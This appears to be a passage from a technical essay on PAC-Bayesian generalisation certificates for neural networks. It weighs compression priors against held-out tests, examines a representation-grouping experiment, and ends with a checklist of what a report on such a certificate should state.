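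The strongest case for a certificate over a held-out test comes from the compression prior, which uses no training data. Lotfi and colleagues' certificate of 11.6% on MNIST is far looser than a held-out test, but it links the guarantee to the network's short description, which a held-out test cannot do. The same method gives no guarantee when the labels are random. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept the result but credit compression rather than the PAC-Bayesian theorem. Their own theorem supports that view, since the certificate can distinguish real labels from random ones only through the prior. With data-dependent priors, a certificate has little advantage over a held-out test except that all the data can be used for training.

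Göring and colleagues instead look for an explanation in the network's internal representation. They trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushes apart the representations of images with the same label. Training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards chance, and the nearest-neighbour error rose with the test error. They read this as evidence that well-grouped representations cause generalisation. The experiment shows that a network can fit its training data without well-grouped representations. But the nearest-neighbour error is also an error on held-out images, so the two rising together is weak evidence for a mechanism.

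### What a report should state

A reader can judge a certificate if the report gives the following:

1. **The network.** State whether the certificate covers the randomised network, one draw, the majority vote or the deployed weights, and give the test error of that same classifier.
2. **The task and the loss.** Give the number of classes, and say whether the bound is on classification error or on a rescaled cross-entropy.
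3. **The examples.** Give n, the number of examples used to fit the prior, and any extra unlabelled data.
4. **The formula.** Give every constant, and say which ones the analyst fixed before seeing the data.
5. **The inputs.** List the training loss and the divergence in nats separately, so that readers can evaluate other bounds on the same network.
6. **The confidence.** Give the total failure probability, including the shares for every prior tried and for sampling the weights, and the number of weight draws.
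7. **The held-out bound.** Test the prior's mean on the n examples in the bound, and give the binomial bound at the same confidence.
8. **A run on shuffled labels.** For a network that has memorised them, a certificate below the error of random guessing almost certainly means a mistake in the theorem or the code.
9. **The baselines.** Say which ones are new runs and which are copied figures, and check that they use the same task and a reasonable prior.
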